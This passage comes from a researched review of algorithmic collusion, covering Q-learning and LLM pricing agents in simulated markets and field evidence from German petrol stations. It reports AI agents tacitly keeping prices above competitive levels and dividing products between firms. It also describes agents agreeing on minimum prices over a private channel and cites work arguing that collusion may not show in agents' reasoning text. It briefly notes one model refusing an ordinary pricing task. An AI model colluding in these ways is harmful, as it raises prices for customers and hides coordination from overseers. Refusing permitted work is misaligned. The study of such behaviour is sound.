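- $\delta$ is the weight on the next round, here 0.95.
- $\alpha$, the learning rate, is the weight of the latest round in the new estimate, here 0.15.

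Suppose both sellers charged 1.93 last round, close to the monopoly price, and the program estimates the value of charging 1.66 now at 6.00. It tries that price, the rival stays at 1.93, and the program earns 0.413. The highest estimate in the row for having just undercut the rival is 5.50. The value based on this round is therefore 0.413 + 0.95 × 5.50 = 5.638, and the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 5.638 = 5.946.

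The estimate fell because the undercut led to a situation with worse prospects, even though it earned more in that round than the 0.337 a price of 1.93 would have earned. If the rival usually answers an undercut with low prices, the 5.50 will fall as well, and later updates will then lower the estimate for the undercut further. A program can learn this way that undercutting doesn't pay, without any concept of a threat.

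Each update changes only one cell, so the program learns nothing about prices it doesn't try. Calvano and colleagues therefore made it pick a random price with probability $e^{-\beta t}$ in round $t$. With their main setting, β = 0.000004, that probability is 67% after 100,000 rounds, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million.

### The founding experiment

Calvano and colleagues gave each program 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 (just below the competitive price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price). Each program stored only the last round's prices, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations, and its table had 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. They ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. A session ended once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds. For α and β in the middle of the tested range, this took 850,000 rounds on average,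 or about eight years if sellers changed prices every five minutes.

Nearly all sessions stabilized. The average collusion index was between 0.70 and 0.90 depending on the combination, and 0.85 at the main setting. In 28% of sessions both programs charged the same constant price, in 37% they charged constant but different prices, and in the rest they repeated a cycle of prices.

Two controls suggest that the programs weren't simply bad at competing. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, too little for punishment to outweigh the gain from an undercut, the index fell to 0.16. Programs without memory, which can't punish, also earned only modest extra profits. (The coarse price grid alone can produce an index of 0.12.)

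Calvano and colleagues then examined what kept prices up. Once a pair of programs had settled on prices, the researchers forced one to make the most profitable one-round undercut, then let it set its own prices again. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both then returned to their earlier prices, in most cases within 5–7 rounds. Whatever the size of the undercut, the rival lowered its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, still above the competitive price of 1.47. The undercutting program also priced low in the round after its undercut, as if it expected the reaction. The undercut reduced that program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

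The most suggestive evidence of punishment came from small undercuts. After one price was cut from 1.78 to 1.74, both prices fell to about 1.55 before recovering. Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment would produce this pattern, whereas a system merely returning to its resting point would be unlikely to move further away first. Across the combinations of α and β, harsher reactions also had a correlation of 0.76 with higher profits.

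Prices stayed high under many changes to the market. The index was 0.64 with three sellers, 0.56 with four, and 0.70 when demand varied strongly at random. The biggest obstacle was an extra seller that entered and left at random, which brought the index below 0.60, though profits stayed well above the competitive level. Punishments became mild and undercutting was often profitable, so something other than effective punishment must have helped to keep prices up, at least in that market.

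The programs learned strategies specific to their partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. The new pairs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, without any further random experiments.

### Taking turns and seeing less

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, simulated Q-learning sellers that set prices in turn rather than simultaneously. The sellers converged to collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. As the number of available prices grew, they more often ended in asymmetric cycles, with prices still above the competitive level. A price cut in such a market may be the next step of the cycle, so an observer needs to know the whole pattern before calling the cut a deviation or a punishment.

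Sellers also can't always see what their rivals do. In a 2021 follow-up, Calvano's group had programs choose quantities instead of prices in a market where demand fluctuated. A low market price could mean either that a rival had produced too much or that customers wanted less. The programs still learned to collude, so a clear view of the rival's moves isn't necessary, although the theory in the first section implies that it helps.

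### High prices from incomplete learning

Critics of these results argue more simply that undercutting would be profitable but the programs never learn this. Suppose a seller that has no memory and gives no weight to future profits last tried a price of 1.66 when its rival was charging 1.47, and earned 0.196. Both sellers have since moved up to 1.925, where each earns 0.337, and have stopped experimenting. An undercut to 1.66 would now earn 0.412, but the seller's table still shows 0.196, so it stays at 1.925 even without a threat of retaliation.

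*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) describes a remedy for this kind of ignorance that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested. After every round, their short-sighted programs updated the estimate for every price, using what that price would have earned against the rival's actual price. In the example, the estimate for 1.66 would rise from 0.196 towards 0.412, and the seller would undercut its rival. In their simulations, prices fell to the competitive level. A real seller could copy this method only if it knew how many customers it would have had at prices it didn't charge.

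According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin similarly attribute apparent collusion between Q-learning programs to imperfect exploration rather than to any sophistication of the programs.

Banchio and Mantegazza describe how two programs' prices can rise together, a process they call spontaneous coupling. Each program's estimate of how well a price performs depends on what the rival was charging when the program tried it. If two programs tend to raise prices at around the same time, each one's record of high prices comes mostly from rounds in which the other's price was also high. Both programs then rate high prices more favorably than a program that raised its price alone would. These correlated errors keep prices high without any punishment, as they did for the mistaken twins in the first section.

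Den Boer and co-authors challenge the evidence for punishment. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, they found that a rival's price cut, a return to the old price and an unprofitable deviation can all occur even when the strategies are neither an equilibrium nor a punishment scheme. A proper test would have to check every deviation a seller could make, which den Boer's team did for a market with two prices. In *Artificial Collusion*, they add that Q-learning programs find collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm that wants to maximise its profits. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, profits after the first 100 rounds make up just 0.6% of the total the program is trying to maximise, yet it needs hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle.

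Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answer some of this criticism in *Algorithmic Collusion*. They reply that the programs of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes explore mechanically, while their own explore at random, and that programs exploring at random do learn genuinely collusive strategies. Mechanical exploration first fills the table with values that are far too high. Each price the program tries then does worse than its value in the table, so the program keeps switching until it finds one that does not. The original experiment included a version of mechanical exploration, which produced almost perfect collusion.

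*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes a related result for a simple game, in which a deterministic rule for choosing what to try always led to cooperation and a randomised rule never did. This fits the idea of coupling, since two identical deterministic programs that start together will keep trying the same prices in the same rounds. So how programs explore matters, but this defence can't show that programs that explore at random rely on punishment.

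Calvano and colleagues point out that profits begin to rise long before the programs finish learning, and that firms can train software in simulation before using it. But simulation helps less than it seems, because a program trained this way would meet an unfamiliar partner in the market and have to relearn much of its coordination.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations differ on whether a seller could earn more by changing how it sets prices. If punishment sustains the high price, no plan for undercutting should earn the seller more against the rule its rival actually uses. If incomplete learning sustains it, some plan will earn more, but the seller hasn't found it.

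Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran this test in the 15-price market, training 1,024 pairs of sellers and then switching learning off. The pairs reached 0.67 on a price-based index, which corresponds to about 0.87 on profits when both sellers charge the same price, so the original result holds up. Forcing a seller to undercut also had the same effect as before. The undercut gained 0.035 in that round but lost 0.208 afterwards, and it was unprofitable overall in 92% of pairs.

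They then calculated each program's most profitable long-run plan against its partner's fixed table. Instead of undercutting once and returning to normal, such a plan might, for example, keep the price just below the rival's throughout the recovery. On average, the best plan raised discounted profits by 17.5%, and both programs were already playing it in only one of the 1,024 pairs. The reactions deter a single naive undercut but not the deviation a good optimiser would choose.

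This is the strongest evidence against learned punishment, but it is hard to reconcile with the original study. Calvano and colleagues report that both programs were playing a best response in about half of their sessions, and that programs lost only 0.2% on average by not doing so. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think this figure covers only the gain from changing one move and then returning to the usual rule. However, Calvano and colleagues describe comparing each program with its best response to the rival. If they did calculate full best responses, the two studies conflict. Differences in training probably explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs is a small sample, so the obvious next step would be a larger run of the original code with the full calculation.

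Their other tests are less decisive:

- **Raising the price.** When they forced one seller up to the monopoly price, the other cut its price in 94% of pairs, as Epivent and Lambin had already observed. That seems an odd way to punish cheating, but a punishment rule can react to any departure from the usual price, in either direction.
- **The return to the old price.** In 89% of pairs, every one of the 225 situations led back to the same price or cycle, so prices would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92% of sessions and read it as a sign that cooperation is robust. Even tables of random numbers returned to their old prices 70% of the time, though they took 14 rounds on average instead of 5. A recovery is therefore poor evidence of punishment.
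- **A rival that does punish.** Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each program with a scripted seller that charged the high price until someone undercut it and then priced competitively forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the programs had undercut it. They evidently hadn't learned a general lesson about punishment, but this can't rule out that they had learned one about their own partner.
- **New partners.** When programs from different pairs met with learning switched off, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Eschenbaum and colleagues had earlier found a similar collapse. They also found that programs able to see only their own last price colluded more reliably with new partners, even though such programs can't react directly to a rival's price cut.

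The main evidence left for the punishment account is that less patient programs and those without memory compete harder. But both changes also affect learning. Calvano and colleagues note that changing the patience parameter, δ, also changes how fast a program learns. Removing memory shrinks the table from 3,375 cells to 15, so the program tries each one 225 times as often and is far less likely to miss a profitable undercut. Punishment and incomplete learning therefore both predict lower prices in the memory test. The patience test is more useful, since incomplete learning doesn't obviously explain why the index fell as far as it did, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used only δ = 0.95 and so didn't check this.

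*Learning to Charge More*, a formal analysis, suggests that the same algorithm can end up in either condition. It proves when high prices persist after experimentation ends, for any number of firms and any finite set of prices, and gives a lower bound on the probability that they emerge. Some of the strategies it considers involve punishment and reward, but high prices can also persist without them.

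Neither camp disputes that the prices are high. It also seems settled that sellers in the 15-price market react to each other in ways that make undercutting for one round unprofitable. Those pairs of sellers are therefore tacitly coordinating, even if their reactions don't fully enforce the price. It remains unclear whether Q-learning programs ever learn to enforce a price fully, and evidence from 2026 suggests this is rare.

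### Two routes to high profit in trading

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) find both punishment and incomplete learning in one simulated financial market, under different conditions, though the two sides of the dispute treat them as rival explanations. Their Q-learning programs act as speculators who know what an asset is worth and trade it before the value becomes public. When they trade aggressively, they push the price towards the true value and reduce one another's profits, so a cartel would trade cautiously. Each program sees the asset's current value and the previous round's price and value, but never the other programs' trades.

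Other traders buy and sell at random. When there is little of this random trading and enough investors ignore news about the asset's value, the price indicates roughly how hard the speculators traded. The programs learn to trade cautiously after a round in which the price moved only moderately in response to the news, and aggressively after one in which it moved a lot. This works as a price trigger, because a speculator who trades too hard moves the price and the others respond with a spell of aggressive trading.

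Dou and colleagues explain how programs can learn a strategy of cautious trading backed by punishment without understanding it. Early on, aggressive trading is profitable because the other programs are still acting at random. Once all of them trade aggressively, it becomes less profitable, and through occasional experiments they learn that caution earns more after moderate price movements. Cautious trading then produces more moderate movements, which reinforces the caution. After a large movement, aggressive trading remains the best choice, and it serves as the punishment.

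With a lot of noise, the price no longer shows who did what, and the trigger stops working. Profits can still be high because the programs share a learning bias, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose cautious trading always earns 1, while aggressive trading earns 6 or −3 with equal chance, an average of 1.5. If a program starts with this average as its estimate for aggressive trading and gives the latest result a weight of one half, a single loss lowers the estimate to −0.75. The program then switches to caution, and once it has stopped experimenting, the estimate stays wrong. A lucky first result would raise the estimate to 3.75, but the program would keep trading aggressively, and the next loss would lower the estimate to 0.375. The program ends up too cautious because it keeps testing estimates that are too high but stops testing those that are too low.

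If all the speculators learn this way, they all trade cautiously and profit, although none restrains the others. Their caution comes from a shared bias, and Dou and colleagues accept that the result might not count as collusion under Calvano's definition. They call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the price-trigger mechanism "artificial intelligence". Both mechanisms make the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

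The two routes respond differently to changes in the market:

| Change | Price-triggered punishment | Over-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| More patient programs | More collusion | Little effect |
| Fewer speculators | More collusion | More collusion |

Someone able to rerun the market could therefore find out which mechanism produces the high profits by varying the noise and how much weight the programs give to future profits. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) shows that profits are high when noise is low or high, but not in between. An outsider who saw only the profits would have no reason to suspect that they have different causes at low and high noise.

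### Programs that plan ahead

The programs described so far only react to the last round. A follow-up paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), describes speculators that also anticipate how their trades will affect later market conditions. The market also includes trend followers, who buy because a price has been rising. When good news arrives, the speculators buy together and push the price above the asset's true value. The trend followers join in, and the speculators then sell at a profit as the price comes back down.

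A bubble is harder to coordinate than a steady high price. Once the bubble is large, each speculator has an incentive to abandon the plan. If no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing whoever prevented it. When trend following was strong, the simulated programs still found such strategies without communicating, by combining several price triggers, and this made the market more fragile. If this carries over to real markets, investigators would have to look for coordination in how a price moves over many rounds as well as in its level.

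Goldstein is confident that results of this kind carry over to real markets, because the programs can't distinguish a real market from an experiment. That removes one source of error, but the main one is that what a program learns depends on the market and the partners it learns with. In the pricing experiments, a new partner undid most of the coordination. It is also unclear how many firms use such programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* points out that most of this research relies on Q-learning, although there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing.

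## How language models price when they compete

Q-learning programs take hundreds of thousands of rounds to push prices up, so it is doubtful that they often do this in real shops. Language models are much faster. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last revised August 2026) puts LLM agents into the two-seller market of Calvano and colleagues. In one example, the sellers opened at 1.50 and 3.75, and by the ninth round both were charging 1.80.

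### What the agent sees and returns

In each round the agent receives a text message containing:

- an instruction in everyday language to maximise the user's profit in the long run
- the cost of a unit, and a price that no customer would exceed
- up to 100 past rounds, with both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit
- two files of notes, one for plans and one for insights, which the agent wrote in the previous round

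The agent replies with its observations, new versions of both files and a price. Nobody tells it the demand formula or that its rival is also a program, and the instructions don't mention cooperation or retaliation.

A Q-learning program learns by updating the numbers in its table, whereas an LLM agent's model does not change, so anything the agent learns about the market has to fit in its prompt. But the LLM agent starts with knowledge of pricing from its training, and it can react to things that a Q-learning program does not take as input, such as the wording of its instructions.

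Fish and colleagues first tested whether the models could find the best price without a rival, because a model that can't might charge too much against a rival by mistake. GPT-4 found the best price in all three runs, and after round 100 it earned at least 99% of the maximum profit in 96% of rounds. Four other models of the time never settled on that price, and Claude 2.1 refused the task in two of its three runs. In another test, GPT-4 succeeded in 12 of 12 runs with its notes but in only 6 of 12 when the experimenters erased both note files between rounds.

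### Two instructions, two price levels

The main experiment paired GPT-4 agents in 42 sessions of 300 rounds each. Half the sessions used one prompt and half used another. Both prompts asked the agents to pursue long-run profit and encouraged them to explore. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second instead invited risky experiments and mentioned that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

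Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were clearly higher with the first prompt and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, while profits came close to the monopoly profit. With the second prompt, the average price was 1.69, and the average profit corresponds to a collusion index (Δ) of about 0.55. The extra information in the second prompt doesn't explain the difference, since agents given the first prompt also said, in 20 out of 20 trials, that a lower price sells more.

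Wording had an even larger effect in auctions where two agents bid for an item and the winner paid its own bid. Bidders kept 11.5% of the item's value on average when reminded that lower bids mean higher profits, but only 0.6% when reminded that higher bids win more often.

The effect of a change in wording is hard to predict. Fish and colleagues rewrote the second prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price barely changed, at 1.685, although the new wording should in theory make undercutting more attractive. The agents' plans also became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model attend to it more.

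The high prices aren't specific to GPT-4. In February 2026, pairs of GPT-5.2 agents with the first prompt charged 1.79 on average. Their profits were lower than they would have been if both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, with a Δ of about 0.43 instead of 0.89, so prices must have varied a good deal between sessions or sellers.

### Price wars in the text and in the prices

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the GPT-4 agents' plans mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60% of them came from agents given the first prompt, whose agents set higher prices. In the rewinding experiment from the first section, Fish and colleagues replaced one agent's plans at rounds 2–13 of every session with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and recorded the price that agent then set.

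Across 3,024 trials the price rose by 0.039 on average. The increase was 0.058 for agents with the second prompt and 0.020 for those with the first, which suggests that the first prompt already made agents cautious. Replacing the plans also meant erasing the agent's insights, which could have changed the price by itself. But when the researchers did the same with sentences about undercutting, prices fell by 0.038, so the content of the sentence clearly mattered. These are modest effects in a market where the competitive and monopoly prices are 0.45 apart. (They also don't establish that an overseer could spot collusion by reading the text, and *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) argues that it couldn't.)

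The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round. After a rival cut its price by 0.10, an agent cut its own by about 0.010 with the first prompt and by only 0.002 with the second. Suppose a seller facing an agent with the first prompt cuts its price from the monopoly level of 1.925 to 1.66 for one round. On these estimates, the agent lowers its price by 0.027 and then gradually raises it again, roughly halving the gap each round. The seller gains 0.074 in profit from the cut and loses only about 0.026 afterwards. The agent's reaction is in the direction expected of a reward-and-punishment strategy, but it is too small to make undercutting unprofitable. The estimates average over mostly small price changes, so they may understate how agents would respond to a deep cut. Still, the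 agents' rivals seem unlikely to start the price wars that the agents write about.

### Sellers that differ

Two firms are unlikely to run the same model with the same instructions and data, so Keppo and colleagues varied one factor at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each row below averages ten runs. A run ended once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

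| Sellers | Average price | Above competitive price | Rounds until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient LLMs | 1.801 | 22% | 195 |
| Two short-sighted LLMs | 1.472 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.619 | 10% | 141 |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.576 | 7% | 151 |
| LLM against Q-learning, learning switched off | 1.506 | 2% | no agreement by 1,000 |
| LLM against Q-learning, still learning | 1.583 | 8% | no agreement by 1,000 |
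| 32-billion against 14-billion-parameter LLM | 1.775 | 21% | 458 |

A threat of future punishment deters only a seller that cares about the future, so both sellers must be patient for such threats to sustain high prices. Prices fell when one seller was short-sighted, but not all the way to the 1.47 that theory predicts. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent held about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. Ordinary price leadership could explain this. If the rival always picks its best reply for the current round, a patient seller does best by charging about 1.64, because the rival then charges more too. The patient seller then earns more than the competitive profit without threatening punishment. The remaining 10% may therefore not be a weaker form of punishment-backed collusion.

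A seller can't punish a price cut that it can't see. In the detailed run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, and the other agent detected this and undercut it at 1.55. This fits the theory well, although prices again stayed somewhat above the competitive level.

Keppo and colleagues think the Q-learning program couldn't interpret the LLM's attempts to keep prices steady. But Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning programs also lose most of their coordination when paired with Q-learning programs they didn't train with. Keppo and colleagues didn't test such a pair, so their experiment can't separate the effect of using different algorithms from the effect of having no shared history.

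**Model size.** In economic theory, unequal sellers can collude if the difference between them gives each a clear role. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger model kept its price steady early on and the smaller one gradually followed. This took longer but led to nearly the same price. However, both models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, so this is a mild test of diversity.

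A smaller set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini complicates the conclusion that differences between agents weaken collusion. Two patient agents charged 2.31, far above the monopoly price. The average price fell to 2.00 when one agent was short-sighted and to 2.09 when only one saw the rival's prices. These lower prices were closer to what a cartel would choose, so they benefited sellers as well as customers. If both sellers charged the average price, Δ would rise from about 0.14 for the patient pair to 0.96 and 0.83, respectively.

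Keppo and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. In three of the four pairings, the price fell to about 1.04, barely above cost and well below the competitive price. The instruction worked, but it made the agents give up almost all their profit, which few firms would accept.

### From two sellers to five

Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These figures use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47 throughout, although competition between more sellers leads to a lower price. The same demand formula gives the correct benchmarks:

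| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above competitive price | Patience needed (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 22% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 46% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 23% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.514 | 1.312 | 2.097 | 15% | 0.62 |

Four sellers kept prices about as far above the competitive level as two did. Five sellers never met the test for agreement, but they weren't competing fully either. The true gap may be larger than 15%, because Keppo and colleagues averaged the lowest final-round price from each run without agreement.

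The last column gives the patience, δ, needed to sustain the monopoly price if an undercut leads to competitive pricing forever. It rises with the number of sellers because an undercutter can take customers from more rivals. But the agents' prompts set δ at 0.95, so patience can't have limited them. More likely, larger groups had trouble finding a common price. That would also fit the unexpected success of three sellers, whose monopoly price is exactly 2.00, a round number and so a natural focal point.

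### Models from different companies

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) mixes models from different companies in a four-seller version of the market. It uses the cheapest model from each company: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the results cover the last 50 rounds of each run.

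| Sellers | Δ | Average price | Runs with stable prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
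| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The four GPT sellers earned less than competing sellers would have, but only because their prices were usually too high for most customers. Someone who looked only at profits would mistake this market for a competitive one.

Final prices depended heavily on opening prices. In every run, Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50, before seeing any rival's price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly stopped moving, so a market that started higher tended to stay higher. In four of the all-Gemini runs, the price settled at 3.00, the opening price. Each seller earned about 0.034 per round, less than half the competitive profit, while a seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54. The agents described this outcome in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

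Punishment explains little of this stability. After round 30, Gemini agents lowered their price only 22% of the time in the round after a rival undercut them, and Claude agents only 18% of the time. Many of these undercuts may have been as small as a cent, so the agents might have responded more to larger ones. But together with the mild reactions that Fish and colleagues measured, the result suggests that LLM agents keep prices high mainly because they stop experimenting, like the Q-learning programs that never discover a profitable undercut.

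Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. The average Δ was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets, but this difference could easily be chance. Markets with two Gemini sellers had a higher Δ than the average of the single-model markets for the models involved, while markets with two Claude sellers and no Gemini had a lower one. None of the differences for two-and-two markets is statistically significant after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. The strongest evidence of an effect comes from the market with one seller of each model, where buyers were almost as well off as they would be under full competition. *Institutional AI* (2026) also suggests that mixing models doesn't reliably help, since Lee reports that its pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

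The model that keeps the price up tends to earn less than its rivals. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini charged 1.85 and DeepSeek 1.79, and the difference shifted substantial profit to DeepSeek. Fish and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave two GPT-4 agents different prompts. The agent with the first prompt charged more, and its rival earned more. An investigator who started with the most profitable seller would therefore often be examining a follower rather than the model that keeps the price up.

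### Splitting up the products

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing products between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model each ran a firm and chose how much of two products to make. Each product's price was 100 minus half the total quantity the two firms made of it. Firm A's unit cost was 40 for the first product and 50 for the second, and firm B's costs were the reverse.

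If the two firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other. The price is 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product and acts as a monopolist, it produces 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800. Buyers then get 67% of the benefit they would have had under competition. In a run with GPT-4.1, the firms divided the products completely, and buyers got 73% of that benefit.

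Lin and colleagues report that agents never returned to a product they had left, even though a firm that re-entered the other's market could have earned up to 200 more in that round. Lin and colleagues infer that the agents understood the threat of retaliation. Inertia of the kind Lee found would produce the same behavior, and distinguishing between the two explanations would require forcing a firm to re-enter.

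The firms' costs alone can't explain the split. It also appeared when the two costs were 49 and 50, a difference that would give the cheaper producer only 51.5% of sales under competition. The firms may have used this small gap as a focal point to identify which product was their own.

### How far the laboratory carries over

In all these markets, the sellers were linked only by their actions in the market. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game for three to eight agents in which some versions included a private channel. Agents with the channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which is open agreement rather than tacit coordination. Agents without any direct channel still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but doesn't report the price level, and identical agents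 with identical costs could match prices without responding to each other. In another experiment in the paper, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code.

A real market differs from these in several ways, and they don't all make collusion harder:

- **Changing conditions.** Costs in these experiments never change, so a rival's price cut is always a choice. In a real market it could mean that the rival's supplier has become cheaper, and a seller that mistook this for an attack might start a price war. Fish and colleagues did vary demand at random and still found high prices, but the changes moved sales at the monopoly price by only about 5%, and both sellers could always see each other's prices.
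- **More sellers.** Fish and colleagues note that Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods, has adopted generative AI for pricing. Such a site can have far more sellers than the two to five in most of these experiments. The evidence for five comes from one model and ten runs, and prices there were closer to competition than with fewer sellers.
- **Closer substitutes.** The standard market gives each seller some loyal customers. If products are identical, the cheapest seller gets all the sales and undercutting pays far more. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that agents like those of Fish and colleagues can keep prices high even then, whereas standard learning algorithms tend to compete them down. The outcome depends on how firms deploy the agents and whom they face.
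- **Longer periods.** Keppo and colleagues stopped each run soon after prices came together. Lee decided against early stopping because a pilot showed that some markets change course late. Fish and colleagues ran their markets for only 300 rounds, which a shop that changes prices hourly would get through in under two weeks.
- **Human supervision.** A manager would probably notice a shop that had priced itself out of the market, as Gemini did at 3.00. The same manager has less reason to question a price of 1.90 that earns more than competition would.

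The laboratory market's formula and numbers have also appeared in many papers since 2020, so a model could have learned from its training data what results researchers expect. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, and Lin and colleagues chose their own numbers, which makes simple recall less likely. A test on real prices would avoid the problem, but in January 2026 Keppo and colleagues considered LLM pricing too new to have produced much public data.

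## What price data from real markets show

The field evidence on pricing software comes from programs simpler than LLM agents, but those programs set prices for real customers, with changing costs and rivals their owners hadn't chosen.

### Working out who uses software

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report each price change to a government database within a minute, so the data cover the whole country. No list showed which stations used the software, so the study inferred its use from changes in how each station set prices.

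Their method looks for structural breaks, points at which a series starts to behave differently. For every possible week, a test compares a station's behaviour before and after, and the best candidate is the week with the sharpest difference. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the authors, summarise the study in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They list four measures of behaviour:

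- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to a competitor's price change
- how strongly its price reacted to shocks in the price of crude oil
- how strongly its price reacted to local weather

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures had their sharpest breaks within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition. A January 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues used a slightly different set of measures. In that draft, stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six changes a day to nine, and stations with a break in response time went from responding in 64 minutes to 54.

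The best reason to trust the labels is that most breaks fell in the summer of 2017, and random breaks wouldn't cluster in one summer. However, any other event that changed the way many stations set prices that summer would also produce a cluster. Two breaks at the same station can easily be close together by chance. If each of four measures had its sharpest break in a random week out of 100, at least two would fall within four weeks of each other at 44% of stations, before any test of statistical significance. The software company a2i Systems told the researchers that it was never active in Germany, although a trade magazine had reported that its product had been available there since the summer of 2017. An "adopter" is therefore a station that began to behave as if it had bought software.

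### Margins with and without a rival

Because stations choose whether to adopt the software, a simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters is misleading. According to the draft, future adopters were already in denser areas and faced more competition in 2016. A well-run station might also be more likely both to buy the software and to earn good margins.

Assad and colleagues therefore used the decisions of brand headquarters, which can encourage adoption by subsidising software and training staff. For each station, they calculated the share of the brand's other stations that had adopted. This share should affect whether the station adopts without reflecting conditions on its own street. In the draft, a share 10 percentage points higher made adoption 6.5 percentage points more likely. They estimated the effect of adoption on margins by dividing the change in margins associated with a higher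 share by the associated change in adoption.

On the published figures, adoption raised margins by about 15%, and only stations with competitors gained. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, and didn't rise if only some did. (Some later accounts give 28% for markets with two adopters, including the review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025). That number comes from a 2020 draft.)

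The 2021 draft shows how precise such estimates are. Its markets are postcodes, and the ranges below follow from its standard errors.

| Market | Change in margin, cents per litre | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Adopter with no competitor | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
| Adopter with competitors | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Two stations, one adopts | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Two stations, both adopt | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

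The usual margin in a two-station market was 8.4 cents, so an increase of 3.2 cents is a rise of 38%. Pump prices rose by 4 cents, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the estimate is based on only about 100 postcodes in which both stations adopted. The ranges in the first two rows overlap, so in the draft, comparing markets where one station adopted with markets where both did gives better evidence than comparing stations with and without competitors.

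Mislabelling which stations adopted the software can inflate the estimate when the calculation uses the brand's decisions. If a brand's support raises true adoption by 40 points but the labels record only 30, dividing the change in margins by 30 overstates the effect by a third. Assad and colleagues argue in the draft that missing some adopters would bias their station-level results towards zero, which is true of a simple comparison. That comparison showed almost no effect in the draft, so the result depends heavily on using the brand's decisions. A brand that rolled out software might also have changed its pricing policy at the same time, although such a change should have raised margins at its stations without competitors too.

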